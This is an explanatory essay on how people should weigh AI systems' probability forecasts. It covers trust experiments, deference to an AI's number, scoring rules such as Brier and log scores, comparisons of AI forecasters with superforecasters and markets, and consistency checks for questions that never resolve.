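People seem to respond only weakly to the percentage. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence rating, shown as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label or a phrase. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong, so a much larger drop would have been reasonable.

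After the participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence and 0.41 if they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. If a calibrated assistant gives many events an 85% probability, about 15% of them will not happen, and a user who treats each of those forecasts as a confident error will unfairly lose trust in the assistant.

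People also struggle to judge an AI's reliability from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was correct, without seeing the models' internal probabilities. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the correct answer the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

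Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" helped more. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, but the finding about length may well still hold because it is mostly about readers. FutureSearch's forecast about colds came with 212 sources, which alone could easily make its 7% more convincing to a user.

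Would it help to show people the probabilities? Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items so that the AI was right on six out of ten, which means that anyone who copied every answer would score 60%. Each version of the test had 20 participants:

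| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| The AI's answer and a probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| The AI's answer only | within 53.5–60.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's answer and its explanation | within 53.5–60.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the groups with AI help did not differ significantly from each other. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities accepted only 55% of the AI's correct answers, and would have scored 13 points higher by copying it every time. People who read its explanations did better than they would have by copying it, probably because a reader can check a logical argument step by step. An explanation of an election forecast is harder to check, so I wouldn't assume the benefit carries over.

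In an earlier puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their scores from 37% to only about 50%. The more confident people were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch, although their unaided scores didn't justify much confidence.

More confident wording isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how likely various claims were to be true, or how far they agreed with various opinions, before and after reading an AI's response. People changed their minds most after detailed, moderately confident responses. Highly confident responses also shifted people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. After unconfident responses, people more often moved away from the AI's view, frequently because they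 had misunderstood which side it supported. The experiment varied words, not percentages, so it doesn't show whether a forecast of 65% persuades people more than one of 95%.

Astral Codex Ten predicts that people will accept a precision from AI that they reject from humans. If a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance, people object that nobody could know that so exactly, but they have seen enough science fiction to expect such figures from a machine. This is a conjecture, and the related evidence is mixed. In experiments published in 2019 by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, lay people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did. Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked percentages because they seemed exact, yet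 in the large experiment percentages earned slightly less initial trust than "high" and "low" labels. A direct test would show people "11%" and "about 10%", attributing each to an AI for some readers and to a human for others.

### Making the AI's number your own

Whether people do adopt an AI's forecast is a separate question from whether they should. Philosophers call it *deference* when a person treats someone else's probability as a guide to their own. A voter defers to the assistant about event A if, for every figure x,

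P(A | the assistant gives A a probability of x) = x,

where P is the voter's own probability. This has the same form as Lewis's Principal Principle, with the assistant in the place of objective chance.

The voter should defer in this way if she thinks the assistant is calibrated on questions like hers and she has no relevant information of her own. If only 60% of its 70% forecasts about elections come true, a 70% forecast is still informative, but she should correct it to 60%. Users may also need to correct a forecast because of how the system works. Murphy's program never submits a probability below 2%, so a hospital manager who gets exactly 2% from it should think the risk is probably lower.

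In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons to defer to an expert. A *database expert* knows more than we do, while an *analyst expert* may know less but is better at working out what a given piece of evidence implies. Someone on holiday treats a neighbor at home as a database expert on whether it is raining there. A hospital manager might treat a statistician who has never heard of the hospital as an analyst expert, and would have to supply the hospital's records before asking for an opinion.

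For an analyst expert, the rule includes the user's evidence E:

P(A | E, and the expert's probability for A given E is x) = x.

An AI assistant with a search tool can be both kinds of expert. It has read more polls than the voter, and it may also be better at judging what they imply. But it doesn't have the voter's own information unless she shares it.

### When the voter knows something extra

Suppose the voter trusts the assistant's 70%, and then a friend on the candidate's staff tells her that the campaign is laying people off. If campaigns in this position lay off staff in 10% of the races they win and 20% of the races they lose, then layoffs are half as likely if the candidate is going to win as if the candidate is going to lose.

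A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3 in the candidate's favor. If the assistant didn't know about the layoffs, the voter should multiply those odds by one half, which gives 7 to 6, or a probability of 7/13 (about 54%). If the assistant had already taken the layoffs into account, she should stay at 70%, because otherwise she would count the same news twice.

There are also cases in between. The campaign may be laying people off because its polls are bad, and the assistant may have seen similar polls. What matters is how surprising the layoffs are to someone who already has the assistant's information:

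| What the assistant had used | Likelihood of the news if she wins, compared with if she loses | Voter's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing related to the layoffs | 1/2 | 54% |
| Polls that partly explain them | 4/5 | 65% |
| The layoffs themselves | 1 (nothing new) | 70% |

It can be hard to tell which row applies. The voter can check whether the sources the assistant cites mention the layoffs, but the figure may reflect the layoffs even if none of them do. If the assistant took its figure from a prediction market, for example, traders who had heard about the layoffs may already have moved the price.

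The voter could also tell the assistant about the layoffs and ask again. Suppose its answer falls from 70% to 62%. It has treated the news as about 0.7 times as likely if the candidate wins as if the candidate loses, while the voter would put that ratio at 0.5. If she regards the assistant as a good analyst expert, she should adopt 62%. If she thinks it is merely well informed, she should apply her own ratio to the original 70%, which gives 54%.

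She should report the news plainly and leave out her own opinion. Andrews and Sarkar found that remarks about a user's optimism or gut feeling could make models' probabilities much less coherent, and such remarks are not evidence about the race.

Inside knowledge matters even more for the hospital manager. Suppose the assistant worked out its 3% from public records, and the manager knows that last month's test of the backup system failed. If such a failure is three times as likely in the year before an outage as at other times, the odds of an outage rise from 3:97 to 9:97, and the probability becomes 8.5%. The manager would be wrong to adopt the 3%, even if the assistant were perfectly calibrated on the information it had.

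Many users will also have an opinion before they ask. If the voter thought the race was even, but had only glanced at two of the polls that the assistant read in full, her earlier opinion adds nothing, and she should adopt the assistant's 70%. Settling on a compromise of 60%, which may be tempting, would make sense if her 50% rested on something the assistant lacked, or if she doubted its record.

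### When the record doesn't cover the question

It is reasonable to defer to an AI system's probability only if the system has a record on similar questions, and some systems now have a fairly good one. Astral Codex Ten reports that a system from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and military attacks. Someone with no special knowledge of such a question has a good reason to adopt that system's figure. The reason is weaker for an ordinary chat assistant, which lacks the extra software built around a forecasting system. Metaculus has estimated that this software improves a system about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

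The blog author rejected two such systems' low figures for a treaty to slow AI because the systems lacked a relevant record. He admits that it is "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview. His reason is respectable, but it should apply equally to welcome answers. If the systems had given the treaty a 40% chance, that figure would have had no better record behind it. Nor did their forecasts about colds in 2040, which he was readier to accept. A user can guard against this kind of selective doubt by deciding, before seeing a system's answer, which kinds of question to trust it on.

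### Many users and one forecaster

The argument for deference so far has been about a single user. When many people defer to the same model, they also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose the voter starts at 50% and then hears from five friends who each give the candidate a 70% chance. If each friend also started at 50% and found independent evidence, each friend's evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3, and all five together would give odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. If the friends all asked the same assistant and repeated its answer, she has heard one forecast five times, and her probability should be 70%. She may not know which of these happened, because friends rarely say where they got a percentage.

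Shared errors can also do more damage than separate ones. Imagine that 500 hospitals plan for a 3% risk of an outage because they all got that estimate from the same assistant, when the true risk is 6%. They should expect about 30 outages instead of 15, and all 500 hospitals will have prepared too little. If the hospitals had made their own estimates, some would have guessed too high and might have had spare equipment or staff to lend.

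A mistaken probability may have spread quickly to markets on the night of the 2018 midterm elections. Westwood and colleagues describe how the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts in its live forecast and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, which they went on to lose. The implied chance of a Republican win rose above 50% on the betting market PredictIt, and US government bond yields jumped for a short time. The traders may have been following the forecast, although some could have misread the same early counts on their own.

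Asking a second company's assistant helps if it uses different evidence or weighs the evidence differently. Often it won't, as when Wheeler's ten chatbots all read the same few sites before agreeing on the midterms. The voter would learn more from a second forecast if she told that assistant to leave out polls and markets. She shouldn't average the two figures, since the second ignores most of the best evidence, but a large gap between them would show how much the first depends on the polls.

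## How is a forecast of a one-off event scored once the outcome is known?

Suppose one assistant gives the voter's candidate a 70% chance of winning and another gives her 60%. Once the votes are in, we can score each forecast against the result without looking for similar elections. We then average each forecaster's scores over everything it forecast. As with a track record, the events don't have to resemble each other.

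The Brier score of a 70% forecast is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if she wins and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if she loses. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if she wins and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if she loses, and scores closer to zero are better.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. The proof for the Brier score, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use to justify their own AI forecasting contest, takes one line. If the forecaster's probability is p and it reports x, its expected score is

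p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states x, its expected Brier score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is lowest, at zero, when x = p. A forecaster that is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%. The expected logarithmic score is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), where higher is better. Its slope, p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), is zero only at x = p, where the expected score is highest.

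The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events very differently. If the hospital has a major outage, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.94 and a forecast of 0.3% gets 0.99, so the forecast that was ten times lower scores only slightly worse. The logarithmic scores are −3.5 and −5.8. A forecast of 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no number of later successes could make up for it. The hospital manager needs to know whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. A contest organizer might prefer the Brier score so that one typing error doesn't ruin a good forecaster's result.

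### How little one outcome shows

Suppose one assistant gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and another gives 60%. If the candidate wins, the result favors the 70% forecast by only 7 to 6 (0.7/0.6). A voter who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the 70% forecast a 54% chance of being the right one. A loss would favor the 60% forecast by 4 to 3 (0.4/0.3).

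It takes a lot of events to do much better. Suppose the two assistants disagree in the same way about 140 independent events. We would expect 98 of them to happen if 70% is right and 84 if 60% is right. If we reject 60% only when at least 94 happen, we will reject it wrongly about 5% of the time and correctly about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. To tell a higher probability b from a lower one a with such a test, the number of events needed is roughly

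[(1.645 √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 √(b(1 − b))) / (b − a)]².

With only ten events and a true rate of 70%, the 70% assistant would have the better Brier score just 65% of the time.

Even the estimate of 140 events is low, because it assumes that one of the two assistants is exactly right. We would need about 550 events to show that the 70% assistant is more accurate, since we would also have to rule out a true rate of 65%, at which the two are equally accurate.

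For rare incidents, an outage is strong evidence when it comes, but it seldom comes:

| Probabilities to tell apart | If the event happens | If it doesn't happen | Independent cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 70% | favors 70% by 7 to 6 | favors 60% by 4 to 3 | about 140 |
| 3% and 6% | favors 6% by 2 to 1 | favors 3% by 97 to 94 | about 260 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | favors 0.2% by 2 to 1 | favors 0.1% by 999 to 998 | about 8,000 |

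For both rare events, the test needs enough cases to expect about eight incidents at the lower rate. At 3% a year, that would take one hospital 260 years, or 260 hospitals one year if their outages are independent. The outages would not be independent if the hospitals all used software from one supplier, because a single faulty update could bring down fifty of them on the same morning.

Elections have the same problem, since a national swing moves many races at once. Imagine 35 Senate races in which an assistant gives each favorite 70%, and suppose the outcomes of any two races have a correlation of 0.2. For estimating the true win rate, n such races are worth only

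n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.2)

independent ones, so the 35 races are worth about 4.5. All 435 races for the House of Representatives would be worth just under 5. If only 17 of the 35 favorites won, we should strongly doubt the 70% if the races were independent. With this correlation, it would be an ordinary bad night. At 4.5 independent races per election, and one election every two years, collecting 140 would take about 60 years.

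A forecaster tested on many unrelated subjects builds up a useful score much faster than one tested only on Senate races, whose outcomes tend to be correlated. Organizers can partly correct for this. In its contests for AI forecasters, Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes might be correlated.

### What goes into a Brier score

An average Brier score of 0.15 means little until we know what the questions were like. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*) showed how to split the score into three parts. Group the N forecasts by the probability stated. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts of pₖ, let oₖ be the share of its events that happened, and let o be the share of all N events that happened. Then

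Brier score = o(1 − o) + Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)².

The term o(1 − o) is the uncertainty of the questions, which the forecaster can't affect. The added sum is the calibration error, which is the same as Foster and Vohra's calibration score. The subtracted sum is discrimination, which is large when outcomes differ greatly between the forecaster's groups.

We can apply this to the 100 candidates from the discussion of track records, of whom 50 won. One forecaster always said 50%, one followed the polls, and one used fundraising as well. Add a fourth, who sorts the candidates by the polls but exaggerates, saying 95% and 5% where 80% and 20% would be right:

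| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Polls | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Polls and fundraising | 0.25 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| Polls, exaggerated | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The exaggerator is the only one of the four forecasters with a calibration error, but still scores better than the one who always says 50%. Exaggeration is also easier to correct than ignorance. A user who knows the exaggerator's record can read a 95% forecast as 80%, but no one can tell from constant 50% forecasts which events are more likely.

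The uncertainty term varies between questions, so scores on different questions aren't comparable. If 3% of hospitals have an outage, a forecaster who gives every hospital 3% scores 0.0291, and one who gives every hospital 0% scores 0.03. Both scores are much better than the election forecasters' scores, although neither forecaster can tell which hospitals are more likely to have an outage.

### Comparing a forecaster with something simple

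Raw scores depend heavily on the questions, so it helps to compare them with the score of a simple strategy on the same questions. In Li and colleagues' test on Polymarket questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, where lower is better. This beat always saying 50%, but was worse than the 0.216 from ignoring what each question was about and giving the overall frequency of "yes" every time. That strategy has a small advantage, because it uses a frequency that a real forecaster wouldn't have in advance.

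A market price is a much harder baseline to beat. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's on the same questions and call the difference the Alpha Score. If the market price is 60%, an assistant forecasts 80% and the event happens, the assistant gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, it loses 0.28. The uncertainty of the questions cancels out, and an assistant that copies every price scores zero. The rule is still proper because the assistant's forecast doesn't affect the market's score. They calculate that detecting an average edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 settled forecasts, and that an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

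For ordinary chat assistants, a good test of this kind came from the 2026 football World Cup. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four assistants search the web about a day before each of the 104 matches. Each gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. Their Brier scores add up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, so they run higher than scores for yes-or-no questions:

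| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | Return on bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting market | 0.469 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.806 | −18% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 0.803 | +10% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 0.814 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.820 | +4% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that no assistant beat the market, which is true on the Brier score, but Grok and Claude did slightly better than the market on the logarithmic score. When two proper scores put different forecasters first, the gap between those forecasters is probably too small to matter, and 104 matches are too few to establish which is better. It is clearer that the assistants' probabilities closely followed the market's. For the first-named team, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, even though Gemini mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its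 explanations.

Profit is a poor substitute for a proper score because it depends on the size and choice of bets as well as on the probabilities. Claude had a slightly better Brier score than the other three assistants, but the last column shows that it was the only one to lose money, because it often bet against the market's favorite.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

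*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test that uses only questions about the future, so no answer can be in a model's training data. "Market" questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates "dataset" questions from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A new set comes out every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer it. A panel of superforecasters answered a sample of the questions in July 2024, and their median forecast beat the best model of the time (p < 0.001).

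The leaderboard now converts each forecaster's average Brier score to a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. A reader pointed out that the index isn't proper. On a single question it depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged the error but said it doesn't affect the ranking. That seems right, because converting the averages leaves forecasters in the same order.

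In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment about novel, one-off events. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

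A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams of superforecasters do better. It also says that some market questions are really about statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and that AI systems may be copying the market prices included in their instructions. An older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

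The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but these are fair objections to a claim about what the best human teams can do. Its own evidence is weaker. It cites an interest rate cut in September 2025, on which superforecasters held at 100% while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut came, but a forecast of 100% gave that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that a forecast of 92% did. The company also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, which would be much stronger evidence if it published the scores.

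### How much the price contributes

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis from August 2026, covers 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 settled market questions each. It reports that 442 of them scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown. None scored demonstrably better after correcting for the 527 tests.

The figure of 442 probably overstates the case, because forecasters saw the market price from ten days before the deadline, while the benchmark's market score uses the price on the deadline itself. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 rather than 0.084, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would score worse than the market. Dominus also compares entries with the older price and finds that 204 of the 273 on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it. Most entries therefore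 still seem not to have improved on the price they were shown, though the published scores behind that count don't show which differences in score are due to luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a clear win. Cassi's system beat the deadline price by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017), when each was tested alone. Dominus takes these two results more seriously than a search through 527 entries would normally allow, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute had picked because it scored well on largely the same questions. The superforecasters' result also rests on only 57 settled market questions, and they had seen the prices too.

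The benchmark's organizers also ran their own simple models on the same questions, with and without the market price. Without it, the models' typical score was 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always saying 50%. With it they reached 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good score on market questions may therefore depend heavily on the traders' forecasts. The result doesn't show how well a full system does without the price, because these models lacked the search tools and extra software of the leading entries. The voter can benefit from the traders' forecasts because her election has a market, but there is no market for the manager's hospital.

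### Results from live contests

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Metaculus meanwhile runs a comparison that avoids several of Good Judgment's objections. Ten professional forecasters answer the questions in the same season as the AI systems, or "bots". The professionals can see each other's forecasts and discuss them, but the bots can't see them. Metaculus combines the ten bots that did best on other questions into a team, and scores it on each yes-or-no question by

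100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it).

A score below zero means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, lists the averages so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
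| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (say 57% instead of 70%). An average of −0.26 means a probability about 0.3% lower. The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The spring gap was not significant either. Metaculus reports a 95% interval for it from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, so either side could still have a small lead.

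This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's, because the people were forecasting at the same time and could work together, but it concerns a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A voter using an ordinary chatbot isn't consulting the best ten. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year.

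### Events unlike the ones tested

We can compute a score without a reference class. But using that score to decide how much to trust a forecast of a new event raises the reference class problem again, because someone has to judge whether the new event is similar enough to the tested ones.

The voter's question closely resembles the many election questions in benchmarks and contests, which have clear criteria and are answered within months. A question about 2040, such as whether colds will become half as common, resembles the questions in those tests much less. ForecastBench asks for some forecasts three, five and ten years ahead, but its first round was in July 2024, so none of those can be scored before the middle of 2027.

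Forecast accuracy depends on the subject as well as on how far ahead the forecast looks. An October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million settled questions from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subjects, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-run questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but they had underestimated progress in AI.

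Alexander reports that the leading AI forecasters make the same mistake. In summer 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 5% happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. An AI system's good general record may therefore not carry over to its forecasts about AI.

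About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question might ask how likely an outage is if the hospital delays its software update. The researchers Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

A causal question is harder still. The manager wants to know how delaying the update would change the risk, but we never see the same hospital both with and without the delay. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare a forecast with how often the event happens, which a frequency theorist could only imagine doing for an election. Forecasting the real world is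 surely harder. Alexander hopes only that the drop in skill from ordinary to conditional and causal questions will be similar in the game and the real world.

Until such results arrive, the manager could combine the AI's figure with a base rate. Suppose an assistant with a good record on public questions gives a 3% chance of an outage, while the base rate for hospitals with the same old software is 6%. If the manager thinks there is an even chance that the assistant's skill carries over to outages, and would otherwise rely on the base rate, the planning figure is the average of the two, 4.5%. The even chance is a judgment, but the manager can improve it by collecting the assistant's forecasts for a few hundred other hospitals and scoring them a year later.

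## How can a forecast be scored when the question never resolves?

The manager can score an assistant on other hospitals because, after a year, each hospital has either had a major outage or not. Many questions never get such a clear answer. Astral Codex Ten's question about halving colds may be one of them. FutureSearch's system gave it a probability of 7%, and Preseen's gave it 8.8%. Nobody can score either forecast until 2040, and the output from FutureSearch's system included the caveat that "measurement may be impossible" even then.

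Even a clear result in 2040 would barely separate the two systems. If colds don't halve, that outcome was 1.02 times as likely under the 7% forecast as under the 8.8% forecast. If they do, it was 1.26 times as likely under the 8.8% forecast. So anyone deciding whether to trust such a forecast needs another way to check it.

### Why the answer may never come

The question about colds has other problems besides its distant date. Colds are not routinely counted, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as the baseline. "Halve" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the total number of colds or to the number of people who catch one each year. If everyone who catches colds went from two a year to one, the number of colds would halve but the number of people catching them would stay the same.

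Careful wording prevents some disputes but not all. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which AI models wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later settled them. The models annulled only 5 questions. When a human expert carefully settled a random sample of 100, 3 needed annulling, and the models had caught only one. The paper estimates that about 3.9% of the questions, or nearly 60, needed annulling. Most of these probably got a "yes" or "no" anyway, so forecasters would have received meaningless scores on them.

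A forecast also can't be scored if it depends on a condition that never occurs. For example, the manager might ask how likely an outage is if the hospital delays its software update, and the hospital might then update on time. Even when the condition does occur, the forecast may not answer the question the manager had in mind. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives.

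Suppose a severe wave of disease would kill 500,000 people, an equally likely mild one would kill 200,000, and a mandate would cut either toll by a fifth. If the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones, the right forecast is 352,000 deaths given a mandate and 260,000 given none. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government imposed a mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. The government needs that answer, but nobody can observe the results both with and without a mandate, just as nobody can with delaying the hospital's update. FutureSearch added such causal forecasts to its product after seeing a draft of the Astral Codex Ten post, so the manager can now ask for one, though there is no firm way to grade it.

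Forecasts can also change what happens. Suppose an assistant correctly tells the managers of 100 hospitals that each has a 40% risk of an outage. They all make repairs, the risk falls to 5%, and five hospitals have outages. The assistant's average Brier score is 0.17, while a rival who said 5% would have scored better, at about 0.05. But if the managers had heard only the rival's 5%, they would have made no repairs, and about 40 hospitals would have had outages.

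If managers make repairs whenever the forecast is 10% or higher, no published figure can be right, because a forecast of 10% or more lowers the risk to 5% and a forecast below 10% leaves it at 40%. Bengio and colleagues' design is meant to find a prediction that stays right after people hear it, and none exists here. The assistant can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, 40% without repairs and 5% with them. Outcomes can then test the 5% forecast, but they can test the 40% forecast only at hospitals that ignore the warning, and those hospitals may differ from the rest.

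Some outcomes make the reward for a good forecast worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks someone to forecast whether it will go bankrupt and pays for accuracy at the end of the quarter. The forecaster earns the most by saying 0%, because the firm can pay only if it survives. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem.

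### Do the forecasts fit together?

Checking whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other requires no outcome. If a system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and a 9% chance that they will halve by 2035, at least one figure is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. Their program takes a forecasting question, has a model write logically related ones, and puts each to the forecaster separately. It then calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. For an event with a stated probability of p and a stated probability of q that it won't happen, the penalty is

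−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p and q add up to 1, the square roots are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, so the penalty is zero. If an assistant gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, the roots are √0.2 = 0.447 and √0.3 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so the penalty is about 0.01. In the imaginary market behind the formula, a trader would move the two probabilities to about 45% and 55% and earn roughly one cent whoever won.

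The penalty for the same discrepancy is larger near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 3% and 99% add up to 102%, as do 50% and 52%, but the penalty for the first pair is about 14 times as large. This suits the hospital manager, for whom the difference between 1% and 3% matters a good deal.

Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. They counted a penalty of 0.01 or more as a failure, and o1-mini failed the rule about an event and its opposite more than half of the time. They then compared the forecasters' penalties with their Brier scores on questions that had settled in the summer of 2024. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

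| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
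| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the only correlation above 0.9 among ten rules, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring inconsistency. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so a test of general ability should predict accuracy too. The error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, and the combined penalty did only slightly better. The second measure of inconsistency, which compares the answers with those of a forecaster who counts simulated outcomes, did clearly better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

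These are correlations across forecasters, so they could help someone choose between two assistants, but they are little help in judging a single answer of 7%. They also come from a small group of models that newer ones have replaced. Paleka and colleagues published a further 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods.

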